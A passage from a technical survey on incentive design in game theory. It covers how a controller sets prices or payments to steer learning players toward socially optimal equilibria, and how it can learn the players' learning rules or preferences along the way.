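da/dt = x\*(a) − ζ = −M⁻¹(a − a°),

where a° is the right set of prices. The proof requires M to be symmetric and positive definite, which means that players influence each other equally in both directions and not too strongly. The Lyapunov function is

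V(a) = (a − a°)ᵀM⁻¹(a − a°).

The proof uses a Lyapunov function that is positive away from a° and changes at the rate −2‖x\*(a) − ζ‖², so it falls until every player is at ζᵢ. Actions are unbounded in these games, so the proof also needs a technical condition on the learning rule to keep play bounded.

We can learn little from this result about a controller without a target, because ζ is a target. The slow equation is the same correction Shakarami and colleagues used. An extension allows any social cost of the form Σhᵢ(xᵢ), with each hᵢ strictly convex, but a controller that knew these functions could find the optimum by minimising each one separately.

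Maheshwari and colleagues (2022) study a harder case, in which firms compete by choosing quantities and the social cost includes their lost profits as well as an environmental cost of λΣxᵢ². Each firm's externality is the damage from its own output plus the profit that rivals lose when its output lowers the market price. They prove that firms using best responses reach the optimum if λ exceeds δ, the fall in the market price per unit of output. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the slow equation is linear and converges for any positive λ as long as every firm produces something.

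Maheshwari and colleagues prove local convergence for road tolls on general networks. The controller moves the toll on each road segment toward the marginal-cost toll for current traffic. It needs to observe only the traffic on each segment, not where drivers start or end their trips. The proof requires that delays be convex and strictly increasing in traffic, and that drivers use every cheapest route at the optimal tolls. The second condition ensures that traffic responds smoothly to small toll changes. The Lyapunov function here is a weighted sum of squared toll errors, with a smaller weight on segments where the marginal-cost price rises more steeply with traffic. The 2022 paper also proves convergence from any starting tolls when all routes run in parallel between one origin and one destination.

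### Steering by the slope of welfare alone

At equilibrium, the controller already knows one of the quantities in the externality formula. A player that is away from the edge of its range adjusts until the slope of its own reward equals its price. Substituting aᵢ for ∂rᵢ/∂xᵢ in the slow equation gives

daᵢ/dt = −∂W/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x\*(a).

The players' own slopes no longer appear in the rule, which Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call the social-gradient flow in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*. The controller raises a player's price while more of that player's action would reduce welfare, and lowers it while more would increase welfare.

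Unlike hypergradient ascent, this rule ignores how the equilibrium responds to prices. Suppose the prices in the usage game are 4 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, so the players use 3.5 and 5.5 units. The slopes of welfare with respect to their usage are −1.5 and −3.5, so the controller raises the prices at rates of 1.5 and 3.5. The externality update gives the same rates, because it moves player 1's price from 4 toward 5.5 and player 2's price from 0 toward 3.5. The hypergradient is (0.125, 1.125), which points in a different direction, but welfare rises along either path.

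Strong monotonicity guarantees this improvement. Let L(a) = W(x°) − W(x\*(a)) be the welfare loss at the current prices. Under the social-gradient flow,

dL/dt = ∇Wᵀ·DF⁻¹·∇W.

Let v = DF⁻¹∇W, so that ∇W = DF·v. The right-hand side becomes vᵀ·DF·v, which is at most −μ‖v‖² because the game is strongly monotone. The loss therefore falls until ∇W is zero. The controller needs to know that the game is strongly monotone, but not the entries of DF.

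The theorem also assumes that welfare is strongly concave and that the optimum is strictly inside the players' limits. It guarantees convergence from any starting prices whose equilibrium is strictly inside the limits and has higher welfare than every outcome where a player is at a limit. If each player in the usage game can use between 0 and 10 units, the best outcome with a player at a limit has one player using 6.67 units and the other none, and its welfare is 13.3 below the optimum. Starting both players at the same price, anywhere from about −2.5 to 10.5, satisfies the condition.

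While the players are still learning, the controller uses the slope of welfare at their current actions and takes smaller steps than they do. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that prices and actions still converge for any learning rule that approaches the equilibrium at a guaranteed rate under every permitted price. But the controller must know in advance a safe set of prices, which depends on the players' private costs, and reject any update that would move prices outside it. Vasileiou and colleagues call this requirement a necessary compromise and suggest that a controller might instead start with a cautious estimate of the set and expand it.

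In a simulated network of five players, the method converged from 100 starting points, whether the players jumped to equilibrium or used best responses. In a second game with two players, the controller rejected no updates after an initial period. Running the controller at closer to the players' speed biased the prices, while slowing it too much delayed convergence. In both games, though, the social cost was the squared distance to a given target, which reduces the rule to correcting the distance from that target. The simulations therefore did not test a controller without a target.

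The social-gradient flow and the externality update differ when the best permitted outcome is at the limit of what players can do. Suppose each player in the usage game can use at most 3 units, so the best permitted outcome is for both to use 3. The social-gradient flow then lowers the price forever, as the controller of Chandak and colleagues did in the same example. Under the externality update, the price settles at 3, the harm each player does when using 3 units, and both players stay at their limit.

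### What the controller needs to know

| Rule | Information needed | Resting points | Proven convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergradient ascent | slopes of welfare and second derivatives of rewards | wherever the hypergradient is zero | to the optimum if equilibrium welfare is strongly concave in the signal |
| Hypergradient by probing | welfare under pairs of nearby signals | wherever the hypergradient is zero | to a point with zero hypergradient |
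| Externality update | marginal externalities at current play | the optimum, if welfare is strictly concave | global in some quadratic network games, local for road tolls |
| Social-gradient flow | slopes of welfare at current play and a safe set of prices | the optimum, if it is inside the limits | from any prices in the safe set |

Whether the externality update or the social-gradient flow needs less information depends on the objective. If welfare is the sum of the players' rewards, its slopes include every player's private benefit. In the usage game, the social-gradient flow therefore needs the 20 and the 3 from the rewards, whereas the externality update needs only each player's usage and the strength of the interference. If the objective is instead a public quantity such as pollution, the controller may be able to measure its slope directly, in which case the social-gradient flow needs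 no information about the players' rewards. The externality update would need each player's own marginal reward in addition to that slope.

The externality update generally requires the players' marginal costs at current play, but not their full cost functions or second derivatives. The controller still has to obtain this information, which the structure of the game sometimes provides. In *Socially Optimal Energy Usage via Adaptive Pricing*, Li, Motoki and Zhang (2023) consider electricity users who affect each other only through the cost of serving their total demand. The users' private costs cancel out of the externality, leaving the marginal cost of supply. The operator moves the price toward that marginal cost and needs to know only total consumption and its own costs.

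Suppose total consumption is 12 − a at price a, and serving z units costs z²/4, so the marginal cost is z/2. The slow equation is da/dt = (12 − a)/2 − a = 6 − 1.5a, and the price settles at 4. More generally, if consumption never rises with the price and the supply cost is convex, the right-hand side falls as the price rises, so it can be zero at only one price. No other pattern of use has a lower total cost than the one at that price. Under any other pattern, the users' own costs plus their electricity payments at that price would be at least as high, and convexity means the supply cost minus those payments would be no lower.

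This argument can cover a water heater controlled by a learning algorithm, because it does not require the users' own costs to be convex. It does require consumption to respond continuously to the price. If the only user is a device that draws 10 units when the price is at most 4 and nothing above that, the price may never settle. While the device is on, the marginal cost is 5, so the price rises past 4. The device then switches off, the marginal cost drops to zero, and the price falls back, so the price keeps hovering around 4. For prices that vary by hour, Li and colleagues prove convergence when the supply cost is quadratic, or when all the costs are strictly convex and sufficiently smooth. *Adaptive Pricing for Optimal Coordination in Networked Energy Systems* (2025) proposes a similar rule for cost functions with kinks.

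If the controller can't determine the harm from the structure of the game, it may have to ask the players, who have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose player 2 in the usage game reports twice the harm it suffers. The externality update then raises player 1's price until player 1 stops using the facility. Player 2 uses 6.67 units, pays nothing and keeps 66.7, compared with 24 if it had reported honestly.

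## Can players be steered if all that is known is that they have low regret?

A controller can steer low-regret players to any equilibrium of their game in which nobody randomises, with average payments that shrink toward zero over time. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove this with almost no assumptions about how the players learn. The controller needs only an upper bound on each player's regret, which is the player's total shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight. The game may also have many equilibria, whereas the earlier methods required exactly one for each signal. However, the target must already be an equilibrium, and at least in the basic scheme, the controller must know the rewards.

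### Choosing between two equilibria

The Stag Hunt from the first section has two such equilibria. With its rewards divided by five so that they lie between 0 and 1, a player earns:

| | Other player hunts | Other player gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 1 | 0 |
| Gather | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both players earn more if they hunt together, but hunting is the better choice only if the other player hunts with probability above 2/3. If both start below that, each learns to hunt less, and they end up gathering, which earns them 0.4 each.

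The simplest remedy is to pay 0.41 to anyone who hunts. Hunting is then the better choice whatever the other player does, but the controller has to keep paying each player in every round, even after both have learned to hunt.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues study a controller that can pay the players up to a cap in each round but cannot charge them. They look for payments that make two quantities approach zero over a long run. The first is the average payment to each player. The second is the directness gap, the distance between the average outcome of play and the prescribed outcome. This distance is the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between how often the outcome occurred and how often it should have occurred. If the players should always hunt together but do so in only 90% of rounds, the gap is 0.2, with 0.1 from the missing joint hunts and 0.1 from the other outcomes.

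### A bonus and a guarantee

The controller pays only players who take their prescribed action. Each of them receives a small bonus α, plus 1 if any other player has deviated. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter now gets 1 + α whatever the other player does. The 1 comes from the hunt if the other player also hunts, and from the controller if the other player gathers. A gatherer still gets at most 0.8.

In any game with rewards between 0 and 1, the prescribed action now beats every alternative by at least α whatever the other players do, so it is strictly dominant. If the others all comply, no alternative has a higher reward, because the target is an equilibrium. If any of them deviates, the extra payment of 1 is at least as large as any reward the player could earn from another action. In both cases, the bonus adds α. Once everyone complies, the controller pays only the bonus.

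The idea of promising payments that rarely have to be made comes from *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first appeared in 2003). In its opening example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one earns 6, an agent alone on the slow one earns 4, and if they share a provider, each earns half as much. An outsider who wants them to separate promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast provider, and 10 to agent 2 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other agent does, agent 1 now earns more by choosing the fast provider and agent 2 by choosing the slow one. They therefore separate, and the outsider pays nothing. The scheme works only if the agents trust the outsider to keep its promises.

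Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that an outcome can be achieved for free in this way exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Any other outcome costs, per round, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. In the usage game, each player could gain 2.67 by using more than 4 units, so keeping both at 4 with payments alone would cost 5.33 per round and raise welfare by only 5. A controller that can charge a price avoids this cost.

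Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that players avoid dominated actions, meaning actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Low regret is a weaker assumption, and a low-regret player can still choose an action that ties with the prescribed one in the rounds played. Zhang, Farina and colleagues added the bonus to break such ties.

### How long it takes

A player that deviates loses at least α compared with complying, so a player with low regret can deviate only in a limited number of rounds. A larger bonus makes deviations rarer but costs more. Zhang, Farina and colleagues balance the two by setting

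α = √ε, with ε = 4n·R(T)/T,

where n is the number of players and R(T) bounds each player's regret, in units of the most that reward and payment together can bring in one round. The directness gap and the average payment are then both at most 2√ε.

For two players with regret of √T over T = 1,000,000 rounds, ε is 0.008. The bonus is about 0.09 and both bounds are about 0.18, so the players take their prescribed actions together in at least 91% of rounds on average. The bounds shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

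The Stag Hunt needs no bonus, because with the guarantee alone a player loses at least 0.2 each time it gathers. Reward and payment now add up to at most 2 per round, so the regret bound allows each player a total loss of 2,000 in a million rounds, or at most 10,000 rounds of gathering. The players therefore hunt together in at least 98% of rounds, and the controller pays each of them at most 0.01 per round on average. The bounds on the share of rounds without joint hunting and on the average payment shrink in proportion to T^(−1/2). The slower general rate covers equilibria in which a player is indifferent between its prescribed action and another.

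### Why a fixed budget is not enough

Although the average payment shrinks, the bound on total payments grows in proportion to T^(3/4). Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget can guarantee success, so some growth is unavoidable.

The argument also works in the Stag Hunt. Suppose the players see the payments on offer before each round and gather whenever gathering together is still an equilibrium with those payments included. They then have no regret for that round. To prevent this, the controller has to offer one player more than 0.4 for hunting while the other gathers. When it does, that player hunts, the other gathers, and the controller has to pay. A budget of 100 runs out after at most 250 such rounds, and the players gather for the rest of the run. Their regret comes only from those rounds, so in a long enough run it is well within the bound of √T.

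Ordinary learning algorithms do not conspire like this. But a guarantee that assumes only low regret has to cover players that do.

### Games with several moves

In a game played over several moves, a controller that sees the players' complete strategies can work out what each player would have earned if everyone else had complied, and make up the difference. Payments of at most 3 per round are then enough. Both bounds again shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), with constants that depend on the size of the game.

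If the controller sees only the moves players actually make, no fixed cap on payments works in every game. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show this with an n-player Stag Hunt. Each round is one of n + 1 equally likely cases. In n of them, one player acts alone, earning 1/2 for gathering and nothing for hunting. In the remaining case, the players act in turn from a random starting point. Everyone earns 1 if all hunt, but if anyone gathers, the round ends and nobody earns anything. Players cannot tell which case they are in.

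If everyone hunts, each player earns 1/(n + 1) per round on average, twice as much as if everyone gathers. To move the players out of the gathering equilibrium, the controller has to reward someone for hunting, which it can do in only two situations. It can pay a player that hunts when acting alone, but players keep doing this after everyone has learned to hunt, so the payments never fade. Or it can pay a player that starts the sequence by hunting and is followed by one that gathers. These payments would stop once everyone hunts, but a given player starts the sequence in only one of n(n + 1) rounds on average, so each payment must exceed n/2 to outweigh what the player gives up by not gathering. With 100 players, that is more than 50, in a game where no reward exceeds 1.

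Steering is still possible if the cap can grow with the length of the run. The controller pays everyone a small bonus when all the observed moves comply. If someone deviates, it pays a large amount P to each player whose own moves complied. These payments cannot make the target dominant, but a player who deviates in the same round as another forgoes P, so two players rarely deviate together. Each player therefore faces opponents that nearly always comply, and its prescribed strategy is already a best reply to them.

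With regret of √T, the theorem for this scheme bounds the average payment by a multiple of T^(−1/8) and the directness gap by a multiple of T^(−1/4). Published summaries give different rates, both correct, because they report different quantities. The overview table of Zhang, Farina and colleagues lists the payment rate, T^(−1/8), while a later paper credits them with the directness-gap rate, T^(−1/4). Players therefore comply much sooner than the payments become small, and halving the bound on payments takes 256 times as many rounds.

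The constants are also large. For a game with ten possible endings, the theorem applies only if play lasts at least about 650 million rounds. At that length, the players deviate in about 1% of rounds, but P is 80 and the bound on the average payment is 2, twice the largest possible reward.

In experiments, much smaller payments were enough. Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested the scheme on three-player Kuhn poker (a very small poker game), a smuggling game with bribes, a small version of Battleship and a game between competing drivers. The players learned with CFR+, a standard regret-minimising algorithm for such games. After ten rounds without payments, the controller began paying a bonus that it adjusted according to how far play was from the target. In most cases, a constant P of 8 or less led the players to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Larger values of P worked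 faster but cost more.

### Advice and correlated equilibria

Some equilibria require players to randomise, and payments alone cannot always steer players to them. In one example, two players each earn 1 if their actions match and lose 1 if they do not. A third player has no choice of action and loses 10 whenever the first two match. Welfare is −8 after a match and −2 otherwise. In the best equilibrium, the first two players each toss a coin, and welfare averages −5.

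Low regret does not lead the players to the target, because they also have no regret if they match every time. Suppose that in every round the players choose an equilibrium of the game with payments, and that they choose one without randomising whenever one exists. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that the controller must then pay at least 2 for any mismatch. The target requires a mismatch in half of the rounds, so the payments cannot shrink toward zero over time.

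The controller can solve this problem by giving advice. It draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its own part. In the larger game that includes this advice, following it is a strategy without randomness, so the same payments work.

Advice can also coordinate players better than independent randomising. In the game with two service providers, when both agents randomise in equilibrium, each chooses the fast provider 80% of the time and earns 3.6 on average. If a coin toss decides which agent is told to take the fast provider, each earns 5 on average. Neither gains by disobeying, because the agent told to take the slow provider would get 3 instead of 4 by switching, and the other would get 2 instead of 6. This is a correlated equilibrium, an arrangement in which every player does best by following its private advice.

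Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that advice and payments can steer players to an even broader class, the Bayes-correlated equilibria, in which the advice can use information the players lack. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* also combines signals with payments, in games where the state of the world is uncertain. It finds that a scheme that works in all such games must include a payment that is the same in every state, and derives the size of the payments from the players' regret.

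The controller doesn't have to choose the target in advance. Zhang, Farina and colleagues give a method that searches for the best equilibrium while steering, with bounds that shrink in proportion to T^(−1/6). In games with several moves, the controller must see the players' complete strategies for this method to work. They left open whether a controller could do the same from observed moves alone.

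### Learning the rewards by paying the players

A controller that does not know the rewards can learn them from how players respond to payments. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) do this for single-move games in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, assuming only that the players have low regret.

A low-regret player may not react promptly to the obvious steering method, which is to raise the payment for one action until the player switches to it. This is because the player's behaviour depends on its whole history. If it has done much better than every fixed action, its regret might be −1,000, and it could then play almost anything for the next 1,000 rounds without breaking its regret bound.

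Zhang, Lin and colleagues instead have the controller gradually move payments away from whichever action the player chooses. Suppose player 2 in the Stag Hunt always hunts, so player 1 earns 1 by hunting and 0.8 by gathering. The controller starts by paying 1 for either action. Player 1 mostly hunts, so the payment for hunting falls and the payment for gathering rises. They balance at 0.9 for hunting and 1.1 for gathering, where either action brings a total of 1.9. The 0.2 difference between the payments then equals the difference between the rewards. The player may keep switching actions, but the average payments still converge to these values. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

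With several players, the controller studies one at a time and pays each of the others 2 for taking an assigned action. It repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. The number of rounds therefore grows with the number of joint actions, which is 1,024 for ten players with two actions each. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that no method of learning the whole game can avoid this growth, though a controller might be able to steer the players without learning all of it.

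After learning the rewards to within an error of ε, the controller computes the best target and steers the players to it, adding at least 2ε to each payment to cover possible errors. It aims to maximise its own objective minus what it pays, so it may keep paying forever if the result is worth the money. In the usage game, a controller whose objective is welfare would aim for about 4.5 units each, which gives welfare of 78.75 at a cost of 1.33 per round. Moving the target to 4 units would add more to the payments than to welfare. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the controller's average result falls short of the best achievable by at most a multiple of T^(−1/4). They also show that with some low-regret players, no controller can do noticeably better in the long run, even if it knows the rewards.

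### Steering from observed moves without knowing the rewards

Yorulmaz and Başar answered the open question in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. Their controller knows the rules of the game and its own objective but not the players' rewards, and it sees only the moves that occur. In a single run, it learns the rewards, computes a target and steers the players toward it. Learning takes about T^(3/4) of the T rounds, or roughly 32,000 rounds out of a million.

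To learn how much worse one action is than the best one, the controller offers two payments for that action in separate tests. Suppose again that player 2 always hunts, so gathering is worse by 0.2. The controller knows only that the difference is between 0 and 1, so it offers 0.25 for gathering in one test and 0.75 in the other. At 0.75, the player gathers in at least three quarters of the rounds, which shows that the difference is at most about 0.83. At 0.25, the payment is so close to the true difference that the player may mix the two actions, and the test may be inconclusive. But the payments are far enough apart that at least one test is always conclusive. The controller then repeats the procedure on the narrower range. For single-move games, the number of rounds this takes grows in proportion to the number of joint actions, while the bound for the earlier method grows with the fifth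 power of that number.

With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium shrink as T^(−1/4), and average payments shrink as T^(−1/8).

| Method | What the controller sees | Directness gap | Average payment | Cap on payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Farina and colleagues, fixed target | complete strategies | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | constant |
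| Zhang, Farina and colleagues, fixed target | observed moves | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/8) | grows as T^(1/8) |
| Zhang, Farina and colleagues, target found during play | complete strategies | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) | constant |
| Yorulmaz and Başar, rewards unknown | observed moves | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/8) | grows as T^(1/8) |

The result covers extensive-form correlated equilibria, a narrower class of targets than the Bayes-correlated equilibria of Zhang, Farina and colleagues. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the controller draws all its advice before the round, without using any hidden information, and reveals each piece when a player needs it. The method also keeps a probability for every combination of complete strategies, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the game. Two-player Kuhn poker, where each player has six decision points with two options each,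 already has 4,096 combinations.

Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method on a Stag Hunt and on two-player Kuhn poker. In the Stag Hunt, the players learned to follow advice almost immediately. The advice was nearly random at first, so they hunted about half the time, and they moved toward always hunting only as the advice improved. This was an easy test, since hunting together is already an equilibrium that each player strictly prefers to keep. In Kuhn poker, the directness gap, the shortfall and the payments all fell over 50,000 rounds of steering after an initial transient.

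### Do players learn separately in each context?

Both methods for unknown rewards assume more than low regret over the whole run. The controller labels each round with a signal, or context, and players must have low regret among the rounds that carry each label. Yorulmaz and Başar also assume that a player keeps a separate learning state for each context and starts afresh when it sees a new one. They use new contexts for every test so that a player's earlier gains cannot offset regret from odd behaviour later. A player limited only to a total regret of 1,000 over a million rounds could act against its own interests throughout an early test of 256 rounds and mislead the controller.

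The assumption is reasonable for programs that run a separate copy of a learning algorithm for each label, which a platform that supplies the software could arrange. It is less plausible for people, or for a program that learns one strategy for all situations, because the underlying game is the same in every context, which gives them good reason to carry over what they have learned. Carrying over knowledge does no harm if the player still responds well to the payments in each test, but it is a problem if the player ignores the labels or is slow to notice that the payments have changed. Yorulmaz and Başar say that replacing this assumption with more standard learning guarantees is an open problem.

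## What if the controller must learn how the players learn or what they want?

A controller must know how its players learn to predict how quickly and by what path they will respond to a payment, and must know their preferences to predict where they will settle. At a price of 4 in the usage game, players with a step size of 0.02 instead of 0.1 still reach 4 units each, but take longer. If an empty facility were worth 24 per unit instead of 20, they would settle at 5 units each, however fast they learned.

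A slow controller can often ignore the players' learning rule, because only their equilibria appear in the equation for its slow updates. The rule matters when time is short, or when the game has several equilibria and the players' path determines which one they reach. The players' preferences matter when the controller calculates the right price instead of finding it by gradual correction. Most methods for learning either the rule or the preferences assume that the controller already knows the other.

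### Choosing among candidate learning rules

Huang and colleagues study a controller that knows the game and has a list of candidate learning rules, one of which is correct. Each rule takes the players' current strategies and rewards, including any payments, and determines their next strategies, possibly with some randomness. The controller can simulate every candidate any number of times, but it gets only one run with the real players.

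One such rule is natural policy gradient, also known as replicator dynamics. When a player has two actions, the rule updates the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Each round it adds the step size times the difference between the actions' rewards. If the other player in the Stag Hunt hunts with probability q, hunting earns 5q and gathering earns 2 + 2q. With a bonus u for hunting, the difference is 3q − 2 + u.

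Suppose both players initially hunt with probability 1/3, their step size is 0.01, and the controller has 500 rounds to raise that probability to 99%. The log-odds must rise from −0.69 to 4.60, which requires an average reward difference of 1.06. A bonus of 1.06 − (3q − 2) holds the difference at that value. The bonus starts at 2.06 and falls to 0.09 as the players learn to hunt. But if their step size is actually 0.007, the same formula raises the probability to only 95%.

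Huang and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that a controller who knows the rule can bring players arbitrarily close to any target strategies by the end of the run. The players must start with a positive probability on every action, and the cap on payments must be high enough. The target need not be an equilibrium, but if it isn't, players may leave it once the payments stop. The proof extends to players with noisy or biased reward estimates if the run is long enough, the estimates point in the right direction on average, and their size stays in proportion to the true reward differences.

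A controller that doesn't know the players' learning rule can still steer them if it can identify the rule early and then reach the target from whatever state play is in by that point. Identification is fast if, at every point of play, some payment makes the candidate rules' predictions differ by at least a fixed amount. The number of rounds needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a 1% chance of error, going from 2 candidates to 59,049 roughly triples the bound on the number of rounds.

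The controller's strategy can depend on everything it has seen so far. Huang and colleagues choose the strategy that maximises

(1/|𝓕|) Σ E_f[β·G(final strategies) − total payments], summed over the candidates f in 𝓕.

Here |𝓕| is the number of candidates, G scores the final outcome, and β sets how much the outcome matters relative to the payments. No other strategy can then reduce the payments or improve the outcome under one candidate without increasing the payments or worsening the outcome under some candidate. A strategy could still do well on average while failing under one candidate, but a large enough β prevents this if some strategy works well under all of them. The proof requires a very large β, which is 2 million for two players, two candidates, 500 rounds, a payment cap of 10 and an extra error of 0.01. Huang and colleagues trained their main Stag Hunt strategies with β between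 20 and 70, using an objective that also rewarded good outcomes along the way.

With few candidates, the controller can keep a probability for each rule and update it after every round. Huang and colleagues tested this in the Stag Hunt with players whose learning rate fluctuated around a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0. They compared it with strategies trained for only one of the two means:

| Strategy | Success, mean 0.7 | Payments, mean 0.7 | Success, mean 1.0 | Payments, mean 1.0 |
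|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained for 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| trained for 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| updates its probabilities | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Overestimating how fast the players learn usually makes steering fail, while underestimating it raises the payments by almost half. The adaptive strategy avoids most of the failures and most of the extra payments. Its training was unstable, which may explain why it succeeded in only 87% of cases with the slower players. The test also made the learning rate easy to estimate, because the controller saw a sample of it in every round, whatever it paid. The average of 36 such samples falls on the correct side of 0.85 about 99.9% of the time.

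In a second experiment, the controller had to find out how each of ten players learned. The players had no rewards of their own, and the controller benefited only if all ten took the same action. Some players learned more slowly once their payments exceeded 0.25, others once they exceeded 0.75, and the rest never slowed down. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations of player types, too many to track one by one, so the controller explored first and then acted as if the most likely combination were true. Small payments don't help distinguish the types, since all the players respond to them in the same way. A trained exploration strategy identified the types with nearly 100% accuracy in 30 rounds, while random payments took more than 300. In the remaining 470 rounds, the controller steered the players about as well as one that had known their types from the start.

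### Estimating a learning rule from a few observations

A controller without a list of candidate learning rules can fit a general formula to the changes in the players' strategies. *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) approximates the learning rule by polynomials in the players' strategies and the payments. The controller already knows the rewards. To collect data, it makes small random payments for a short time and records how the strategies change.

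Many polynomials fit four or five observations, so the method imposes two conditions that any sensible learning rule should meet. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and each player must move, on the whole, toward actions that earn it more. The controller then uses model predictive control. It plans a sequence of payments that brings the predicted play close to the target without large payments or abrupt changes, makes only the first payment, observes the result and plans again.

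With four observations of a Stag Hunt, the method brought the final probability of hunting to within about 0.0002 of the target, on average over 100 starting points. The average error was 0.66 with a small neural network trained on the same conditions and 0.78 with a regression that ignored them. Steering also cost about a twentieth as much as with either alternative. The method was less reliable across 50 Stag Hunts with different rewards, where its average error was 0.18, but the alternatives still did much worse.

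Canyakmaz and colleagues also steered a version of rock-paper-scissors in which replicator dynamics are chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point eventually lead to completely different play. Long forecasts are useless in such a game, but a controller that replans constantly needs only short ones. After 11 observations, their controller brought the players to within 0.005 of the equilibrium on average.

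### Learning preferences from equilibrium responses

If players settle at an equilibrium inside their limits, the slope of each player's reward equals its price. Every observed equilibrium therefore gives the controller one equation about each player's preferences. Suppose that the controller of the usage game knows that player 1's slope has the form c − b·x₁ − d·x₂, but not the three numbers. It tries three pairs of prices:

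| Prices | Usage | Equation for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 | c − 5b − 5d = 0 |
| 4 and 0 | 3.5 and 5.5 | c − 3.5b − 5.5d = 4 |
| 0 and 4 | 5.5 and 3.5 | c − 5.5b − 3.5d = 0 |

The only solution is c = 20, b = 3 and d = 1. The same observations give player 2's numbers.

The no-regret scheme of Vasileiou and colleagues does this for slopes that are polynomials in all the players' actions. It fits the coefficients by least squares because the recorded prices are noisy, and it discards rounds where a player is at a limit, since the slope need not equal the price there. The players must play the exact equilibrium in each round. The method of Zhang, Lin and colleagues for learning rewards from payments requires only that the players have low regret, but it covers games with a finite list of actions.

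The scheme learns how to reach a target, but the controller already knows the social cost that determines it. If the objective is the sum of the players' rewards, the players' responses alone may not reveal the target. Suppose that each player in the usage game also loses 0.5xⱼ², where xⱼ is the other player's usage. This loss doesn't depend on the player's own action, so both players respond to every price as before. But the optimum falls from 4 units each to 3.33, and the right price is now 6.67.

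### Probing versus steering

A controller that holds both prices at 4 sees each player use 4 units in every round. It learns only that c − 4b − 4d = 4. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do c = 20, b = 4 and d = 0.

The mistake is harmless until the target changes. To move the players to 5 and 3 units, the controller should charge 2 and 6. With the wrong numbers, it charges 0 and 8, and the players use 6 and 2 units instead. To tell the two sets of numbers apart, the controller has to try unequal prices, which move the players away from the optimum during the test.

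Control theorists call this variation "excitation". They measure it with an information matrix, which adds up the products of the quantities that multiply the unknown numbers. Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much the controller has learned about the combination of unknowns it knows least well. Under constant prices of 4, that eigenvalue stays at zero. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the eigenvalue grows faster than log t, where t is the number of rounds. Earlier methods typically needed persistent variation, which makes the eigenvalue grow in proportion to t.

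This weaker requirement lets the controller probe less and less often. In each round, it compares the information it has gathered with a threshold proportional to t^γ·log t, where 1/2 ≤ γ < 1. If it has too little, it draws random prices and updates its estimates. Otherwise it charges the price computed from its current estimates. With γ = 1/2 and a proportionality constant of 1, it would probe in about 920 of the first 10,000 rounds (9%) and 13,800 of the first million (1.4%).

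The scheme's 1/√t rate applies to the squared estimation error, so the error falls as t^(−1/4). Regret, the sum of squared differences between the actual social cost and its minimum, grows at most as √t·log t. The average unsquared difference therefore shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving this bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. A larger γ improves the estimates faster but requires more probing and weakens the regret bound.

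The controller still needs to probe deliberately when the players' behaviour varies randomly, and this variation can bias its estimates. If players respond to a price slightly different from the announced one, the errors are correlated with their usage, and ordinary least squares stays biased however much data it gets. Vasileiou and colleagues avoid this bias by offering each probing price three times. The controller combines the first two responses so that their independent errors cancel on average, and uses the third to check that play is far enough from the limits. The rates stay the same, but regret is now measured against a controller that knows the preferences and faces the same disturbances.

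### Adding a physical state and a balanced budget

In many applications, players' actions change the conditions they face later. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies players who share a state, such as pollution levels in several seas. The next state is a linear function of the current state and everyone's actions. Each player's cost is quadratic in its own effort and in the distance between the state and the one it prefers.

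Play is divided into seasons. At the start of each, the controller announces payments for every period, and the players commit to plans that form a Nash equilibrium. A payment can depend on the state and the player's own action, and can include a fixed amount. The controller knows its own goal and how the state evolves, but it has to estimate each player's preferred state and cost weights.

If the controller knows these preferences, it can choose payments that make the social optimum the equilibrium and add up to exactly zero over the season, so that it breaks even. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe every set of payments of this form that does both. While the controller is still learning the preferences, the payments no longer balance exactly. In the usage game, a controller that charges 4 per unit and returns 16 to each player breaks even when both use 4 units. If it charges 3 per unit in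 the mistaken belief that both will then use 4 units, it returns 12 to each player. Both then use 4.25 units and pay 12.75, which leaves the controller a total surplus of 1.5.

The controller adds a small random change to its payments in every season instead of setting aside rounds for probing. In season h, the size of this change is proportional to h^(−γ). The change cannot shrink too fast, because it affects the data only through the players' responses and their effect on the state. The proof requires γ to be below 1/(4n), where n is the number of quantities in the state. Noise in the observed states and actions would bias ordinary least squares, so the method subtracts the expected bias, which requires knowing the noise variance. Here the smallest eigenvalue must grow slightly faster than the square root of the largest, a stronger condition than in the one-period games of Vasileiou and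 colleagues.

Over H seasons, the bound on average regret has one part from estimation errors and one from probing:

H^(−1+4nγ)·log log H + H^(−2γ).

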